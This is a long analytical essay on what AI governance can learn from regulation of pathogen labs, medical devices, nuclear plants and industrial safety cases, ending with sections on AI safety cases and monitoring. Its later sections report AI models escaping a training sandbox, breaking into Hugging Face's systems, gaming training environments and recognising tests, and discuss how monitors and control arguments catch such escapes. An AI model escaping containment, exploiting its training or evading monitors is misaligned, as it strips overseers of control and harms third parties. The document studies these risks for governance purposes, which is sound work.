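Karnofsky had tried the method himself on farm animal welfare, by talking to one specialist, Lewis Bollard. He learned that the first version of a standard can matter disproportionately, because later revisions tend to aim for about the same level of participation. He also learned that a company has reasons to keep its word even without audits. A whistleblower or an undercover investigator may expose it, and a false claim to meet a standard can amount to fraud against customers or shareholders. Bollard suggested meeting companies early in the drafting of a standard, and Karnofsky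 passed this on to people working on AI standards. This is one of the few documented uses of a lesson from these studies, though a small one.

The call also showed the risk of relying on non-specialists. Karnofsky had heard that some financial regulators work every day in the offices of the company they supervise, which he thought would be an interesting model for AI. When someone questioned this, he could not confirm it and withdrew the claim as probably wrong. But the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long stationed resident examiners at the largest American banks, as a specialist in bank supervision could have told him.

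In June 2024, Karnofsky published a list of the studies whose authors had agreed to share them, in a short post titled *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*. The list has about 40 entries. Nuclear power, aviation, finance and dangerous pathogens are well represented, and other topics include fair trade, doping controls in boxing, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Moritz von Knebel wrote six of the studies. Karnofsky had paid for most of them, while other authors worked for free or adapted work they had written for another purpose.

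Karnofsky wrote that the studies had been informative and helpful. He said he had hoped to write up his reflections after reading them all, but it had taken so long that he was publishing only the list. The post still contained no reflections in April 2026, so readers have the studies but no account of which lessons recurred, which contradicted each other, or which changed his mind.

### Two programmes for dangerous germs

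Two studies on the list cover the same subject in neighbouring countries. Rose Hadshar's *A case study of regulation done well* is about Canada's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. She wrote it for the consultancy Arb Research in about 16 hours, mostly from Canadian government documents and a conversation with someone at the Centre for Biosecurity, the government body that enforces the rules.

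Canada passed the law in 2009 and brought it fully into effect in 2015. Anyone who works with a listed pathogen needs a licence, and people who handle the most sensitive ones also need a security clearance. There are about 1,000 licence holders. Inspectors visit laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens every year and those in the next group every three years. They visit laboratories with moderate-risk pathogens only about every eight years, although those laboratories apparently account for a disproportionate share of exposures. Laboratories must report accidents, and the Centre does not punish them for doing so. It often starts by telephoning to ask what happened.

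Hadshar thought the system worked well compared with others. In 2021–22, laboratories resolved 98 per cent of compliance problems on time. No laboratory had lost its licence, and there had been only one prosecution since 2009. But she found that the Centre's main measure of success rewards fixing problems more than avoiding them. The median accident report arrived six days after the accident, which she thought too slow for a serious one. She considered the system less suited to extreme events than to ordinary ones, because an extreme event may leave no chance to correct anything.

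She put a probability on each claim, which is unusual and makes the study easier to use. She was 75 per cent confident that the system is effective compared with others, and 60 per cent confident about the incentives. Each figure is the chance that she would still believe the claim after another 40 hours of work, so it measures how settled her opinion was. If she spent those hours reading more government documents, she could remain just as confident and still be wrong.

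The most useful remark about AI came from her interviewee, who had regulated tobacco before moving to the Centre. In the interviewee's experience, people who work with pathogens want to comply because they care about public health, while people in the tobacco business were less interested in it. The interviewee expected commercial motives to be more common in AI. If so, a regulator that responds to an accident with a polite phone call might get less honest answers from an AI developer than from a university virologist.

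In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), who worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the American equivalent, the Federal Select Agent Program. They interviewed three former officials with experience as inspectors in the programme. Laboratories must register before handling any pathogen or toxin on a government list. Registration requires FBI background checks and an inspection, and the laboratory must also have plans for security, staff safety and emergencies.

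The programme's main weakness is that its list covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous. It misses any new one that a scientist might create by making a milder germ more contagious, and such engineered pathogens could cause the worst disasters. Canada has a list too, but it also requires laboratories to assess the risk of pathogens that nobody has classified yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya concluded that AI regulation should likewise combine checklists for known dangers with a duty to assess unfamiliar ones. They admitted that risk assessment becomes very difficult when uncertainty is great enough, and that governments might have to slow or pause AI development until better methods exist.

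Hadshar reached a similar verdict on Canada to the one Anderson-Samways and Acharya reached on the American programme, but from opposite evidence. She counted it in Canada's favour that no laboratory had lost its licence, while they counted it in the American programme's favour that about ten laboratories had had theirs suspended or revoked by 2016, when about 300 were registered. Each inference is reasonable by itself, because high compliance may mean that laboratories are careful and suspensions may mean that inspectors are strict. If both results count as success, though, the number of suspensions and revocations does not show whether a regulator is good. Accident counts from before and after the rules came in would be more useful, but Hadshar found no Canadian data from before the 2009 law.

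Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledged that some of their lessons for AI did not rest on evidence from the programme. These were proposals, such as licensing, that AI experts already had reason to favour and for which the programme offered an interesting model. *Frontier AI Regulation* had cited the same programme as a precedent for licensing AI development five months before their study.

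### Microsoft's two rounds

Microsoft, which develops AI and had invested heavily in OpenAI, began by studying international institutions. In spring 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence efforts". The UN Secretary-General supported the idea, and others suggested copying the bodies that oversee civil aviation or assess climate science. Less than a year later, the search for a single institution had faded, because AI poses too many different problems for too many different organisations.

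Microsoft's book *Global Governance* (2024) has chapters on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, CERN, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a group of bodies that coordinate financial regulation. The experts were sometimes discouraging about their own examples. Findlay, for instance, pointed out that the nuclear industry had been little involved in the IAEA until recently. This matters for anyone who wants a body like the IAEA for AI, because companies have most of the AI expertise.

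Microsoft next asked how other fields test their products. Its Office of Responsible AI brought together outside experts from eight fields in December 2024, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* introduced their written studies in June 2025. The fields took roughly three approaches to testing.

| Approach to testing | Fields and experts | What Microsoft took from them |
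|---|---|---|
| Strict tests before a product goes on sale | Civil aviation (Paul Alp), medical devices (Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen), nuclear energy (Pablo Cantero and Gerónimo Poletto Antonacci), pharmaceuticals (Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter) | Strong assurance of safety, but expensive and slow to adapt |
| Tests that mainly inform people about changing risks | Cybersecurity (Stewart Baker), bank stress tests (Kathryn Judge) | Suits systems that interact with a changing environment |
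| Tests that depend on the application | Genome editing (Alta Charo and Andy Greenfield), nanoscience (Jennifer Dionne) | Risks are easier to assess once the use is known |

Many of these people had spent their careers in the field they wrote about, unlike most of Karnofsky's authors. Carpenter, for example, is a Harvard professor whose research includes the regulation of medicines. All the experts said that policymakers had to weigh safety against other aims, such as efficiency and innovation, and that early choices about testing are hard to reverse.

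In Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard explained that drug regulators concentrate on trials before a medicine goes on sale. They sometimes require further tests afterwards, but these do not always happen. The manufacturer already has its approval, so it has less reason to hurry, and the regulator has limited staff to follow up. Software testing developed in nearly the opposite way, with less strict testing before release. Companies came to rely on outside researchers who find security flaws in products already on sale, sometimes paying them a "bug bounty". Craig Deckard wanted AI companies to test both before and after release, but she thought it would be very difficult to give both equal emphasis.

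A government that requires an AI developer to keep testing a model after release should also decide in advance who will check and what the developer loses if the testing stops. A deadline after which permission to sell the model lapses would be more effective than a reminder.

Microsoft's main lessons were much broader, and experts in any field would probably agree with them. Its white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (August 2025) combined the eight studies with recommendations for policymakers. It identified three qualities that make testing reliable: rigour, standardisation and interpretability. If a developer gives its model a virology quiz, rigour means knowing whether a good score shows that the model could help someone in a real laboratory. Standardisation means that another tester would get the same score, and interpretability means that the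 developer knows what to do if the score is 60 per cent.

Microsoft says learning from other fields has "helped further shape" its approach to AI governance and its contributions to public policy. It does not name any test it added or release it delayed as a result.

### A drug regulator and four technologies

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The report paid particular attention to the riskiest class of medical devices, which includes implanted pacemakers. Before a manufacturer can sell such a device, it normally has to give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is poor.

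Stein and Dunlop wanted something similar for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to pass approval gates, and the burden of showing whether a model was safe would fall on them rather than on the regulator. Their fees would help pay for the regulator's experts, and the regulator would keep monitoring models after release.

Microsoft's experts had studied medicines and medical devices too, but Microsoft compared general-purpose AI more closely with genome editing and nanoscience, where rules depend on the application. If a model is like a pacemaker, someone should approve it before release, because a trial can show whether it does its one job safely. If it is like a nanoparticle, which could end up in a medicine, a phone or a building, much of the testing has to wait until somebody has a use for it. A language model has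 no single purpose, which favours Microsoft's comparison. But an AI developer may have to worry that someone will steal its model and use it to attack a power station, which is not usually a concern for a nanotechnology company. If a model has a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen an application, that favours approval before release.

Michael Vermeer took more care over the choice of comparison in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), written for RAND, an American research organisation. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In his view, the right comparison depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear controls rely on physical material that is hard to make and that inspectors can count. They are a better model for AI if dangerous systems need large, visible resources than if people can copy those systems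 as easily as other software.

In the early 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but the software spread anyway, and the government had relaxed most of the controls by 2000. Frontier AI resembles both encryption and nuclear technology in part. Training a model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which are easy to see, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. An argument over whether AI is "like" nuclear technology can therefore drag on unless people say whether they mean training or the finished model.

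### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Karnofsky had asked how an inspector can be independent of a company and still understand it well enough to judge it. The American nuclear industry found one answer after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission blamed the operators' training and the industry's attitude to safety as well as the equipment. That December, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set their own standards and check whether they met them.

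INPO sends a team of its own staff and "peers", who do similar jobs at other companies' plants, to each plant about every two years. They typically spend about two weeks on site, watching people work, interviewing them, and comparing what they see with INPO's written objectives. A shift supervisor from another plant will notice when a colleague skips a step and know whether it matters. The team then reports to the plant's managers, and INPO scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

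The report is confidential, which makes staff more willing to talk but prevents customers and neighbours from seeing whether the local plant got a 1 or a 4. INPO puts pressure on plants in other ways. Chief executives learn at an annual meeting which plants have done well and which have not, and few want to explain a bad score to their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the scores when setting premiums.

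In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why competitors would submit to this. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power as a whole, so a badly run plant threatened the owners of well-run ones. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to help pay the victims of a large enough accident. And because most utilities were regional monopolies, a plant in Georgia could explain its maintenance methods to one in Illinois without losing a customer.

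The industry also had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. In 1987, it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. Early in 1988, INPO's president told the board of the utility, Philadelphia Electric, that its management had failed, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees thought peer pressure and regulation worked together, because INPO knew what was wrong but utilities took its criticism more seriously after the NRC had shown that it would shut down a plant.

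An AI version would have experienced staff from several developers visit another developer. They might sit in on a decision to release a model, read the model's test results, and ask why the company thought its safeguards were good enough. They would understand the answers better than most government inspectors. This would help with the skipped test discussed under internal audit, because a visitor who runs the same test at another company would know how long it takes and what excuses people give to avoid it.

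But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. A visitor from a rival could learn more in two weeks than the host wants to reveal. The host can't easily find a visitor who isn't from a rival, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers, whereas the nuclear industry had dozens of plants to draw on.

AI companies may also have less reason to prevent one another's accidents. In an invented case, an accident at one developer leads the government to halt the whole industry with probability *q*, and each rival then loses $4 billion. Otherwise, customers leave the careless developer and each rival gains $1 billion. A rival that cares only about money expects to lose from the accident if:

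*q* × $4 billion > (1 − *q*) × $1 billion

This is true when *q* is above 20 per cent. Below that, the rival expects to profit from the accident, so it has no commercial reason to help prevent it. Nuclear utilities had little to gain from one another's accidents, since a household in Ohio could not switch to a reactor in Florida. A government that wants AI companies to police each other can raise *q* by credibly threatening to act against the whole industry. It could also make every developer contribute to the damages, as American law does for reactors.

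American plants became more reliable over the following decades, and none had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Nobody can be sure how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC had caught in time.

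In 1989, after Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world founded an association that also used peer reviews. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, but the reviews did not protect its plant from the 2011 tsunami. They had focused more on how people ran a plant than on whether its design could withstand a flood, so the association later widened them. Peers are good at spotting departures from normal practice, but not at noticing when normal practice is inadequate. Inadequate practice may be the more serious problem in AI, where so much practice is new.

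The other case is Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry adopted after Bhopal. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the code had no serious penalties for companies that ignored it, and some may have joined for the reputation. Together with Peach Bottom, this suggests that peer review needs someone who can punish a company for a bad result. A peer review system for AI without that could resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

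### What such studies can establish

People tend to study industries that now look safe and credit whatever rules those industries have. Suppose 40 industries adopt a safety standard that has no effect, and each has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster over the next decade. On average, 36 will have a clean record, and a case study of any of them could make the standard appear to have worked.

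Georgia Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, another study on Karnofsky's list, describes how NASA isolated the astronauts, their spacecraft and their samples for 21 days after the first Moon landing in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. There turned out to be none. For *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, Degroot (2023) examined the archives. According to History News Network's *Science Historian*, he found that NASA officials knew the quarantine probably would not contain a lunar germ if one existed, but oversold it to the public, and it looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

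Karnofsky had foreseen the problem and asked for cases of failure, such as the credit rating agencies. But he also decided which proposals to recommend for funding, and he had no formal method for choosing cases. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had largely picked cases by intuition, with *Safe before sale* and *Catching bugs* among their examples. Anderson-Samways had co-written *Catching bugs*, so this was partly self-criticism.

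They responded by searching all the American federal agencies they could find data on. They scored each agency on five features that an AI regulator might need, including how many restrictions it imposes, what share of its staff have doctorates, and how heavily it has fined large companies. They estimated how much an agency deals with risk and uncertainty by counting related terms in its regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with a combined score nearly twice that of the Federal Reserve, which came second. The search also turned up agencies that AI researchers had apparently overlooked, such as the office that licenses commercial rocket launches.

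The method is crude because it counts words rather than assessing the quality of an agency's work. For example, the highest-scoring FDA regulation is about food labels, and the Department of Energy's is about saving energy in consumer products. Anderson-Samways and colleagues discarded their measure of attention to rare disasters because its results were not valid, although it may be the most important measure for frontier AI. They presented the scores only as suggestions for what to study next. The search is an improvement for that purpose because it selects agencies by how they regulate rather than by their industry's reputation. But it picks only high scorers, so finding out whether these features reduce accidents would require studying low scorers too.

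Sponsors are another source of bias in these studies. None of Microsoft's three lessons would require a company to get permission before releasing a model. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and thanked her for her help with the call. The Ada Lovelace Institute does not sell AI, but it campaigns for stronger regulation and published its study as the EU was settling its AI Act. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and Microsoft published the eight expert studies separately from its own summary, so readers can check whether the company left out anything inconvenient. A sponsor's influence on the choice of industries is harder to detect, because the sponsor chooses them before the experts write anything.

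The best defence of case studies is that one example is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, proves that a government can license research before there is a product and can find inspectors who understand it, even though Anderson-Samways and Acharya chose the program for that reason. It is little evidence of how likely an AI licensing scheme is to succeed, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya warned that governments have struggled to hire AI experts. Case studies are also good for finding problems that someone designing rules from scratch would not have thought of, such as drug tests that stop mattering once the drug is on sale. Finding out whether a borrowed solution would work for AI requires testing it on AI companies.

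## Safety cases adapted to frontier AI, from 2024

The safety case is one of the few borrowed methods that AI companies have started to try on themselves. In the industries it comes from, a company must argue in writing, with evidence, that a dangerous plant or machine is safe enough to run. If the argument is unconvincing, the company is not allowed to go ahead.

### The operator's duty to argue

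Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other dangerous industries adopted it later, sometimes after a disaster. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and since the early 1990s British law has required operators of offshore platforms to write safety cases.

Companies traditionally showed that a plant was safe by following detailed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the operator persuades them otherwise. A safety case goes further than an American meat plant's food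 safety plan, because the operator also has to argue that the result is safe enough.

A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the operator wants the reviewer to accept, for instance that a chlorine store is safe enough to run. The evidence includes test results, calculations and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The context is the set of conditions in which the argument holds, such as how much chlorine the store contains and how far away the nearest houses are.

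The argument in a safety case is easy to overlook. An engineer may have a report showing that a valve closed within two seconds in each of 200 tests, but somebody still has to explain why two seconds is fast enough to protect the town, and why a valve that works in a warm workshop will also work outdoors on a cold night.

Long arguments in prose are hard to follow, so engineers often draw them. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this purpose in the 1990s. It has a shape for each part:

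| Part | Shape in GSN | Chlorine store (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the main claim) | Rectangle | The store is safe enough to operate |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Ten tonnes of chlorine, 400 metres from the nearest houses |
| Strategy (how the argument divides the claim) | Parallelogram | Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | Automatic valves will stop a leak before gas reaches the houses |
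| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on 200 valve tests |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The team has found every serious hazard |

Arrows run down the page from each goal to whatever supports it, until every branch ends in evidence. A diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. A reviewer who doubts the valve tests can see which claims depend on them.

The diagram can also make a weak argument look orderly. The whole case here depends on the oval at the side, because a hazard the team never thought of has no branch.

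There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners think they do. Some safety engineers have long complained that safety cases create false assurance, because it is hard to write a good one or recognize a bad one.

### What an AI safety case could rest on

Frontier AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the valve test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make for a system's safety into four categories. An inability argument rests on evidence that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument rests on measures around the system that would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument rests on evidence that the system would behave well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument rests on the judgement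 of AI advisers that have earned people's trust, and applies to systems too advanced for people to assess by themselves.

Inability arguments are the easiest to support with existing tests, but a developer can no longer use them once its model can do serious damage. The developer then needs evidence about its safeguards or the model's behaviour, both of which are harder to test.

Clymer and colleagues also worried that people trying to prove a system safe will mainly notice evidence that it is. They recommended that regulators consider a "risk case" as well, in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous.

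### From a draft to a decision

Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues described how a developer would produce such a document and who would use it. All five authors worked at GovAI, and three of them (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) had written the paper on risk thresholds. In their proposal, one team inside the company writes the safety case, another reviews it, and senior managers decide whether to train or release the model. An outside auditor could do the review instead, or a regulator could review the case and make the decision.

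One sketched safety case covers a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account could use. Its objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The case uses an inability argument, in which the developer sets capability "red lines" and presents evidence that the model does not cross them, such as test results and reports from outside red teams. The case expires after a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, or after more than a limited amount of further training, and the developer then has to write a new one.

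No test can directly show a probability of 1 in 10 million. The developer can show that the model failed certain tests, but must then argue that a model that fails them is that unlikely to cause such an event. Estimates of AI risk can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so this argument is much weaker than the test results it relies on. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their sketch would be adequate even for 2024 models.

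They were clearer about what a safety case adds to a frontier safety framework. A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one model in one setting. A safety case can document that the developer ran the tests its framework requires, and doing so would have exposed the skipped hacking test in the internal audit example. But it must also justify the framework itself. If the framework sets a threshold for hacking ability, the developer has to explain in the safety case why a model just below that threshold is safe enough to release.

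Buhl and colleagues thought governments could introduce safety cases gradually. A law might first require developers to submit them without giving anyone the power to block a release, so that officials could practice reviewing them before much depended on the result. A stricter law could make release depend on the safety case, as licensing laws do for operating nuclear plants. Courts might also use an old safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

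The choice between safety cases and a law that prescribes particular tests resembles the choice between principles and rules, and Buhl and colleagues drew on *From Principles to Rules* to analyse it. They added that a regulator can probably review safety cases more thoroughly when only a few developers have to submit them. But rules are usually public and fairly short, so outsiders can check whether the regulator enforces them, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Officials who never have to specify good practice may also come to rely on the industry to tell them what it is.

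When a company uses safety cases voluntarily, its own employees or firms it has hired review them, so its managers decide how much proof to require. At an AI company, those managers may have promised investors a launch date. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to convince a regulator who loses nothing if the reactor stays shut.

### AISI's agenda and a template for cyber risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, its research director, announced that AISI would work with others to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any yet built, particularly for the risk that people lose control of them. Even a sketch that fails is useful, because it shows which claims nobody yet knows how to support and so where research is needed.

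In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, AISI and GovAI staff also addressed the nearer-term problem of how a developer could argue that its model lacks the hacking abilities that would pose an unacceptable risk (Goemans et al., 2024). They thought that developers who tested their models were already relying on an argument for safety but leaving most of it unstated. They wrote that argument out using Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation related to GSN.

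The template divides the main claim into smaller ones in several steps. The developer first writes risk models, which describe who might use the AI model and for what. For example, one risk model might describe a criminal group with little technical skill using the AI model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they derive proxy tasks from parts of the attack. The model might have to find a flaw in a copy of the hospital's booking software, write code to exploit it, and get from the first computer to the server that holds patient records.

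The testers then define the evaluation setting: which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and whether it works alone or helps a novice. Finally, they connect the results to the claim. Working alone, the model finds the flaw in 12 of 20 attempts, exploits it in 1 of 20, and never reaches the patient records. The developer concludes that the model would not get the criminals into the hospital's records, and repeats the exercise for every other risk model.

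This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model able to carry out the real attack could also do the proxy tasks. If the simulated hospital has better security than most real ones, a model could fail the test and still succeed in a real attack. The second is that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they didn't, its failure shows only that they could not get it to succeed.

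The invented results show how easily this can happen. The model exploited the flaw in only one of 20 attempts, but if its chance of success really is 5 per cent on each independent attempt, a group that tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The zero successes in reaching the patient records are not conclusive either, because a model that can reach them in 14 per cent of attempts would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty. Both problems arise even if nobody improves on the testers' elicitation.

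Under-elicitation, in which testers get less out of the model than attackers will, damages the argument more than a badly chosen proxy task does. A bad task invalidates the branch for one risk model, but general under-elicitation invalidates every branch, because they all depend on the same method of testing. A developer can reduce the problem by hiring outside testers, allowing many attempts, and adding a margin for future improvements like the one Buhl and colleagues suggested. Each measure strengthens the evidence that the model is incapable, but the margin is a forecast and may be wrong.

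Less than two years after Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, it also no longer suited OpenAI's strongest model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its new model Astra might have reached "Critical", a capability threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position can hardly argue that its model is incapable of serious hacking, so OpenAI needed a different kind of argument.

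### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised and published

In its 2025 safety framework, Anthropic promised something close to a safety case. For models that might pursue misaligned goals, the company said it would "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies on the forum LessWrong, quotes this commitment beside Google DeepMind's promise that internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve its response when a model reached an "alert threshold". Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "safety case", and one of these bodies must find the safety case adequate before the company makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available.

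Both companies have published parts of safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic released three sketches of what a safety case might contain for a model more dangerous than any it had at the time. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of whether a model can act stealthily and understand its own situation. They proposed an inability argument, which holds that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming against its developer. The argument covers one kind of risk and, like AISI's cyber template, is weakened if testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities.

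Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much closer to a full safety case. The core argument in its section on misaligned models has eight numbered claims, several of which rest on sub-claims. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its own assessment of their alignment.

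The main claim is stronger than any of the four below it, which range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely". That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. They would not be largely independent if models recognise tests and behave well during them, since this could skew both the alignment assessment and the tests of the models' hidden capabilities. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

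Claim 6 applies if Claim 3 is wrong. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then mitigate catastrophic harm. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent (both figures are invented), there is a 0.8 per cent chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would not contain. Most such cases might never lead to a catastrophe, and Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But to get from 0.8 per cent to the 1 in 10 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the other claims would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 80,000, which claims at this level of confidence cannot do.

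Outsiders have started to check this kind of work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's August report also contains a review by its own AI model, Claude. Such a review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent.

It is less clear what happens if Anthropic fails to make its case. Mowshowitz repeats a criticism from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the company's 2026 policy gave up its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot provide enough assurance about a risk. A nuclear operator whose safety case fails does not get its licence, whereas Anthropic's managers would still have to decide what to do.

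### OpenAI's guidelines after the July breach

Most early work on AI safety cases was about releasing models, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did serious harm before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, recounts the company's 21 July disclosure. A combination of OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used several more vulnerabilities to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The problem had begun two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment.

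In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the tasks involve running code and using the internet, the model can do damage during training, and it may also learn that cheating can raise its score. In September, another model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

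On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

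The fullest account of the guidelines is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI Publishes AI Training Safety Guidelines*, a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds some technical details. OpenAI asks developers to do the following:

- Check training tasks, using both people and AI agents, for flaws that let a model score well by cheating. Track whether models recognise tests. Keep the model's written reasoning away from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
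- Secure the sandbox and the computers that host it, and attack both repeatedly to find gaps. Keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor runs for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- Have someone other than the authors write a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
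- Give the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist a veto each. Hold the senior leader in charge of the run responsible for the case, and make safety count in performance reviews.
- Let auditors and internal oversight bodies see the case. Be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines it.
- Investigate the causes of serious incidents in the training process, publish the findings, and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

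The dissent report closely resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommended. The technical measures also fit their categories, with the work on training tasks supporting a trustworthiness argument and the sandbox and monitors supporting a control argument. The company relies little on an inability argument, which makes sense because it suspects its best model has critical hacking skills.

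The individual vetoes are stronger than a joint decision, because a research head who wants a run to continue can't outvote the head of safety. But all three veto holders belong to senior management. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He also thought an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He considered the guidelines a large improvement on existing practice, but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

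Under the definition that Buhl and colleagues use, a safety case has to be an argument that an outcome is safe enough, but most items on OpenAI's list are practices. A developer could follow and thoroughly document everything on the list without showing how likely the next run is to hurt someone. Showing this requires an argument from the practices to the remaining risk, and OpenAI says it is still working on a framework. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a model's release or its use inside the company.

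### How well the monitoring claim holds up

Monitoring is the part of OpenAI's argument with the most published evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI ran its new monitors on recorded activity from the July breach. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents got into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so they could have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape.

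OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That supports the claim that monitoring can catch an escape quickly, but the model had still reached the internet, so containment had failed.

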